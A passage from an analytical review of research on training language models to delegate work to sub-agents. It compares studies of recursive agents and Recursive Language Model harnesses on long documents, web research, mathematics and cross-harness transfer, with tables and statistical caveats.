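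It is also unclear whether the advantage holds on long documents. The system averages about 94% on inputs of up to 64,000 tokens and 66% on inputs of 131,000 or more. Lumer and colleagues compare the score at each length with Codex's overall average, which gives little evidence of how Codex performs on long inputs. Replacing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness raised the overall score to 89.8%, so changing the model affected the score almost as much as changing the harness.

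### Which comparisons exist

Testing whether training in delegation transfers requires running both the untrained and the trained model, each alone and with sub-agents, on tasks deeper or longer than those in training. The studies of untrained harnesses cover only the untrained model (the first two columns of the table below).

| Study and test tasks | Untrained, alone | Untrained, with sub-agents | Trained, alone | Trained to delegate |
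|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues, deeper crafting and longer transcripts | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lyu and colleagues, deeper crafting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, passages hidden in longer conversations | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sandlund, longer aggregation tasks | Yes | Described, not scored | No | Yes |

Only Lyu and colleagues' experiment has an entry in all four columns. On hard tasks, the model with sub-agents solved 0.5% before training and 70% after. The harness was the same in both cases, with the same limits on steps and levels, so it can't explain the difference alone. However, the trained agents may have used more of the steps they were allowed.

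Zhang and colleagues also used the same harness before and after training in their test on hidden passages. However, a model may be able to pass this test just by searching well, so the result is weak evidence about longer aggregation tasks.

Training in a harness can also teach a model the harness's conventions. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on records of Qwen3-Coder's work. In these records, 16% of the turns marked a final answer incorrectly and 13% misused a variable when giving one. Correcting these mistakes before training made the resulting model much better. Some of the benefit of training may therefore come from learning to use the harness rather than learning to divide a problem.

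### Training on 14,000 tokens, testing on 320,000

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) comes closest to filling the gap for aggregation. Its harness has only two tools, one that reads a chosen stretch of the document and one that launches a sub-agent. It has no Python session, so the model must do all the counting and combining itself. Each instance of the model has an 8,000-token context window.

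Sandlund trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to imitate synthetic examples of good delegation. For counting, each agent splits its part of the document among sub-agents until the pieces are small enough to read. When order matters, an agent reads one stretch, updates a running result and passes the rest of the document to a new agent. The training documents had at most 14,000 tokens, and the questions differed from those in the benchmarks.

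| Score on *Oolong-synth* (0 to 1) | 10K tokens | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen, reading the whole document | 0.536 | 0.388 | – | – | – |
| Trained Qwen, delegating | 0.606 | 0.535 | 0.561 | 0.464 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5.4, reading the whole document | 0.718 | 0.600 | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.479 |

The trained model keeps 78% of its score when the document becomes 32 times as long, far longer than any document in its training. This is good evidence that a learned way of splitting documents can carry over to longer ones. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is less certain, because each score is based on 30 questions and has a margin of error of up to 0.17.

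Some ways of combining results did not carry over. On a task that asks for the most common words in a document, the trained model's score fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000. Sandlund found that the model lost information when it combined the replies. The same could happen when finding the most common spell across several episodes.

Sandlund gives no scores for untrained models in this harness but describes their behavior. Qwen, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 delegated only sporadically. They sometimes tried to read the entire document in one context or handed a sub-agent the original question unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at dividing the document, but it launched so many sub-agents that it used more than $300 on a 100-question test, and its counts were too high. Sandlund adds that it seemed to do fairly well with an unlimited context budget, but a full test without restrictions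 would have cost too much.

These models did badly in a harness that offers no code and little advice, whereas GPT-5 did well as an RLM, where it could use its programming skills and follow worked examples in the instructions. The benefit of training therefore depends on how much of the strategy the harness already supplies. RAO's harness supplies a good deal, since it has a Python session and its *Oolong* instructions suggest how large the pieces should be. An untrained model might do fairly well there on long transcripts, and running the original 30-billion-parameter model in that harness would be an easy way to test this.

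## Does learned delegation work on other kinds of task?

If training a model to delegate web research made it better at web research, that would show that the method works in another domain. It would be more surprising if a model that learned to delegate in one domain also delegated well in another, because it would then have learned something general about dividing up work. Most experiments train and test in the same domain, so they can't show whether the skill transfers.

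### Research on the web

Gandhi and colleagues also trained agents on DeepDive, a set of questions that Lu and colleagues built by following links between facts in large databases. In one question, the agent has to identify an unnamed historic state in Southeast Asia from clues about a royal adviser, identify the state's last ruler, find a legend connected with that ruler, and find the year a film of the legend came out (1962). Each search after the first depends on the result of an earlier one.

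Two versions of Qwen3-4B, the model from the crafting game, were trained and then tested on 50 held-out questions. The last three rows of the table cover only the questions that both versions solved.

| | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 24% | 40% |
| Steps | 5.2 | 121.2 |
| Seconds | 13.3 | 233.0 |
| Tokens | 19,900 | 561,400 |

The recursive agent answered more questions correctly, but it used 28 times as many tokens and took 18 times as long, with almost no delegations running in parallel.

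The recursive agent may have done better just because it searched more. The single agent had a 256,000-token window at test time and could have continued well past five steps, but training had taught it what Gandhi and colleagues call a simple, short-horizon strategy. They didn't repeat their 25-attempt test on DeepDive, where 25 attempts would use about 500,000 tokens per question, slightly fewer than one recursive run.

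### Twelve questions against twenty

With 50 questions, 24% is twelve correct answers and 40% is twenty. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the 16-point lead has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it could be due to chance.

Both agents answered the same questions, however, which makes the comparison more precise. Only the questions that one agent solved and the other failed help to separate them. The recursive agent must have solved eight more of these than the single agent. The table gives the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if the two agents were equally good.

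| Solved only by the single agent | Solved only by the recursive agent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 9 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 10 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 11 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 12 | 7.7% |

The result is therefore significant at the usual 5% level only if there were at most two questions that only the single agent solved. Gandhi and colleagues don't report that number.

The training curves make it more likely that the lead is real. After 75 updates, the recursive agent's success rate was more than eight points higher, and each update included 128 attempts by each system. The true advantage on new questions could well be closer to eight points than to sixteen. Each system also had only one training run, and another pair might have given a different gap.

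### Dependent steps and easy tasks

Even when sub-agents can't work in parallel, they can help by keeping the web pages from one search out of the context for the next, which might make each search more reliable. Small improvements compound over several searches. If a question takes five searches and all of them must succeed, 75% reliability per search gives a success rate of about 24%, and 83% gives about 40%. An improvement of eight percentage points per search would therefore be enough to explain the whole DeepDive result.

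The recursive agent also went deeper on the questions that only it solved, with an average tree depth of 4, compared with 2.9 on questions that both agents solved. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that it spends more computation on harder tasks. But the limit was four levels, so nearly all the runs on questions that only it solved must have reached it. On a chain of dependent searches, an agent could reach the limit by answering one part at each level and passing the rest down. Testing a higher limit would show whether it lets the agent solve more questions or just makes it slower.

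Delegation helps less when a task is easy. Gandhi and colleagues tested this with ART-E, a dataset of questions about a user's emails. The agent can search the inbox and read messages, and it needs to find only one relevant email. They trained Qwen3-14B with and without sub-agents, and the single agent eventually caught up with the recursive agent. A sub-agent told to find the email has almost the same task as its parent, so delegating helps little.

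Whether a task counts as easy depends on the model. The model in the email experiment had more than three times as many weights as the one in the DeepDive experiment, so the single agent may have caught up partly because its model was stronger. The web-research results in *From Delegation to Coordination* fit this explanation, since an already strong model gained only one point from the best kind of delegation training.

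At the other extreme, some tasks have inputs too long for any current context window. In *Post-Training RLM Agents for M&A Diligence*, the legal AI company Harvey describes its own system for reviewing company documents before a merger. These reviews can involve up to 80 million tokens. Harvey's Recursive Language Model harness raised scores, measured as the share of grading criteria met, by an average of 39.1 percentage points across seven models. Harvey then trained a root agent with reinforcement learning and reports a further improvement. Because the harness produced a large gain before this training, much of the benefit on very long inputs may be available without training a model to delegate.

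### Copies that do the arithmetic

*General learned delegation by clones* trains a model to delegate in mathematics and in questions that require combining facts from several documents. Its method, SELFCEST, gives Qwen3-4B one tool, which launches copies of the model in separate contexts. For example, to find the first three digits of 612² + 99³ + 16⁵, the root agent launches three sub-agents to calculate the powers. A fourth adds the results to get 2,393,419, and the root agent answers 239.

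The root agent earns 1 point for a correct final answer, minus penalties for length. The penalty for its own writing starts at 512 tokens and approaches 0.3 points. A second penalty, of up to 0.2 points, depends only on the length of the longest sub-agent. Sub-agents share this reward unless they break the required format. Without that exception, five of eight training runs ended up worse than the untrained model, and the other three were unstable.

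The table compares the trained system with the original model working alone. The token counts include prompts and context.

| | Original model: accuracy | Tokens | Trained to delegate: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long arithmetic expressions | 68% | 2,028 | 83% | 1,705 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 47% | 3,928 | 47% | 1,850 |
| MATH-Hard (competition mathematics) | 50% | 1,124 | 57% | 932 |
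| 2WikiMultiHopQA (linked facts) | 65% | 1,214 | 70% | 644 |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 35% | 2,417 | 51% | 810 |

The delegating model is at least as accurate as the original model on every test and uses fewer tokens, so extra computation can't explain its lead. But the original model had no training on these tasks, and ordinary training might have improved its accuracy or shortened its answers. The gains also depend on how easily a problem splits. Arithmetic expressions come with their parts marked, and on these the delegating model also beat a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length, which scored 69% using 6,306 tokens. On MATH-Hard, that version was more accurate than the delegating model, at 66%, but used five times as many tokens.

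Only the arithmetic experiment included a model trained without sub-agents. This model was trained with the same reward, whose length penalty put it at a disadvantage. Its answers averaged 1,455 tokens, a length that loses 0.29 points, whereas a root agent could have five sub-agents write 500 tokens each without any penalty. The trained single agent did worse than the original model when both could use more than about 1,500 tokens, which the paper attributes to the penalty. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a well-trained single agent would do.

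On the questions about linked facts, the model could read a document only by launching a sub-agent with that document's key. The original model with a retrieval tool scored 23% and 14%, well below its scores when it read everything directly. Training evidently taught the model to read in this restricted way. The experiment did not include a single agent trained to use the retrieval tool, so it is unclear how much the sub-agents themselves helped.

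The abstract also says that SELFCEST generalises beyond its training distribution in both mathematics and questions about documents, but no table gives a score for a kind of task left out of training. The three mathematics results come from a model trained on all three kinds of problem. A comparison of training mixtures provides the closest thing to evidence of transfer:

| Training problems | Accuracy on AIME |
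|---|---|
| AIME only, one pass | 30% |
| AIME only, seven passes | 39% |
| AIME, MATH-Hard and arithmetic | 47% |

The paper takes this as a sign that arithmetic practice teaches the root agent to delegate in other kinds of mathematics. That is plausible, because arithmetic offers many clear examples of splitting a problem into parts. But the mixture also included MATH-Hard, which is much closer to AIME. Training on AIME and arithmetic alone would show whether arithmetic or MATH-Hard helped. The original model also scored 47% without this training, so the mixture avoided a loss of accuracy rather than producing a gain.

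### Learning from one benchmark, testing on four

The clearest test on tasks outside the training set comes from RLM-Qwen3-8B, a small model that Zhang and colleagues trained to run the session in a Recursive Language Model. For training data, they had the much larger Qwen3-Coder attempt 750 tasks from LongBenchPro, a collection of questions about long texts, while Qwen3-8B answered the sub-questions that Qwen3-Coder delegated. Of the 2,250 records this produced, they kept the 1,072 that scored above zero and lasted more than one turn. They then dropped turns too long for the small model's context window.

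Each remaining turn of the root agent became a training example. The input was everything that had happened so far, and the target was the code Qwen3-Coder wrote next. Training took only 48 GPU-hours. Zhang and colleagues then tested the model on four benchmarks it hadn't trained on.

| Score (%) | Qwen3-8B alone | In the harness, before training | In the harness, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
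| CodeQA | 4.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 2.0 | 14.0 |
| *Oolong-synth* | 0.0 | 24.0 | 32.0 |
| *Oolong-Pairs* | 0.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the effect of training as a 28.3% gain, the median of four relative improvements that range from 21% to 600%. In percentage points, the gains range from 0.9 to 12. On CodeQA and *Oolong-synth*, the harness alone added 22 and 24 points, and training added another six and eight. Each of these tests has 50 questions, so training produced only three or four more correct answers. BrowseComp-Plus has 150 questions, and the gain there is much too large to be due to chance.

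The training and test tasks are all questions about long inputs, and the model works on them in the same Python session. Zhang and colleagues point out that some habits are useful in every case, such as inspecting the input first and sending short pieces to sub-agents. Transfer from one set of long-document tasks to others is a smaller step than transfer from a crafting game to web research.

### Better splitting or fewer coding errors?

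The training could have improved these scores without teaching the model where to split a problem. Qwen3-8B's weakness had been coding, and the training examples were all code for the harness. The corrections that made the trained model much better also concerned only formatting.

Training also cut the average cost of an *Oolong-synth* question from $0.19 to $0.04, and the cost on the other benchmarks by half or more. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to better decisions and fewer mistakes. A model that stops making syntax errors saves the turns it used to spend fixing them, but one that launches fewer unnecessary sub-agents also saves money, so the lower cost doesn't show which explanation is right. One could test this by counting how many of the untrained model's failures involved broken code or a badly formatted answer, and how many of those questions the trained model solved.

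Results from a larger model help separate the effects of training from those of instructions. FriendliAI's *rlm qwen3 30b a3b v0.1*, a hosting company's copy of a model card, describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained as a root agent with reinforcement learning. The tests included a hint to plan before acting and used the same four benchmarks, with fewer documents per question on BrowseComp-Plus.

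| Score (%) | Untrained | Untrained, with hint | Trained, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 22.0 | 38.0 | 42.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 11.6 | 18.7 | 29.7 |
| *Oolong-synth* | 33.8 | 24.0 | 47.2 |
| *Oolong-Pairs* | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.0 |

The card emphasises the difference between the first and last columns, which is 20 points on CodeQA, but the hint alone accounts for 16 of those points. On BrowseComp-Plus and *Oolong-synth*, training clearly adds a gain that the hint alone doesn't. The card doesn't specify which tasks the model trained on, so we can't tell from these results whether its skill at delegating carried over from another domain.

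The gains on *Oolong-synth* were also limited to questions whose answers aren't numbers. On those 38 questions, the trained model scored 60.5%, compared with 42.1% for the untrained model without the hint. On the 12 questions with numerical answers, which depend most on handling every line correctly, it scored 4.9%, compared with 7.3%. Twelve questions are too few for a firm conclusion about how training affects numerical answers.

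On *Oolong-Pairs*, the untrained 30-billion-parameter model scored 42.9%, while the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 5.2%. FriendliAI cautions that the two experiments used different instructions and software, but the gap is large enough to suggest that general ability, especially in coding, matters more on this task than either kind of training.

### Choosing the split

LongCoT-mini makes it easier to study how a model divides a problem, because its problems have many interdependent steps. They cover mathematics, chemistry, computer science, logic and chess. GPT-5.2 did better overall in Zhang and colleagues' harness, but much worse in mathematics until they added hints about how to divide the problems. They also gave GPT-5.2 similar hints without the harness.

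| Problems solved (%) | Overall | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 38.7 | 26.0 |
| Model alone, with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 |
| In the harness | 50.6 | 5.6 |
| In the harness, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 |

The hints for the harness contain no solution to any particular problem. They describe a general procedure:

1. Ask a sub-agent to list the problem's parts and which parts depend on which, without solving anything.
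2. Send out every part whose inputs are ready, and include those inputs in the request.
3. Check each answer before using it in another part.
4. Assemble the final answer from the checked results.

The root agent is told to do no mathematics itself and warned that models which try to solve these problems in the Python session score close to zero. GPT-5.2 could follow this procedure when told to, but it rarely found a good way to split a mathematics problem on its own, so choosing how to divide a problem is a separate skill from solving the parts or writing working code.

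The hints had very different effects outside the harness. In mathematics, GPT-5.2 did better with hints alone than with hints and sub-agents, which suggests that a good plan mattered more than separate contexts. Similarly, Liang and colleagues trained a mathematics model to split problems within one context. But in logic, the hints lowered the score of the model working alone from 53.6% to 19.1%. Zhang and colleagues found that without a Python session to keep the sub-tasks apart, the model became confused on the more program-like problems.

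A method that helps with one kind of problem can be harmful with another, so transfer between domains is harder than transfer to longer or deeper problems. A model trained on transcripts might learn to cut every input into equal pieces, which would be useless for a chain of calculations that each depend on the one before. To delegate well in both cases, the model would have to recognise which kind of problem it has.

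### Training across domains

Recursive Agent Optimization doesn't test whether delegation learned on one kind of task helps on another, because Gandhi and colleagues trained a separate model for each domain. They call a general agent that transfers its delegation strategies across domains an important next step, and say researchers need to find out which training tasks best teach a model to divide up work.

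The crafting and web-research agents both started from Qwen3-4B, so a first test could compare the existing crafting agent with the untrained model on DeepDive questions in the same harness. If the crafting agent did better, a second test could check whether a single agent trained on crafting improved as much, since practice with any Python harness might help.

*EdgeWise* (2026) tests whether learned delegation transfers between harnesses. It trains a small model, which could run on a user's own device, to decide when to hand work to a much stronger model in the cloud. The small model learned this in Terminus-2, a harness for command-line tasks, and was then tested in other harnesses with GPT-5.5 as the stronger model. Scores are the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts.

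| Harness | Small model alone | GPT-5.5 alone | Small model delegating to GPT-5.5 | Saving compared with GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 (used in training) | 29.1% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 35% |
| OpenHands | 20.2% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 25% |
| Pi | 21.4% | 79.8% | 76.4% | 26% |

In the unfamiliar harnesses, the delegating system scores about three points lower than GPT-5.5 alone and saves less money, but most of the benefit remains. The percentages are consistent with a test of 89 tasks, so three points is a difference of only three tasks. This is good evidence that a model can learn when to ask for help without depending on one piece of software. However, the tests all used the same kind of task, and much of the skill in *EdgeWise* is judging when a stronger model is worth its price. A recursive agent can call only copies of itself, so it gains nothing from delegating unless it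 has found a useful way to divide the work.
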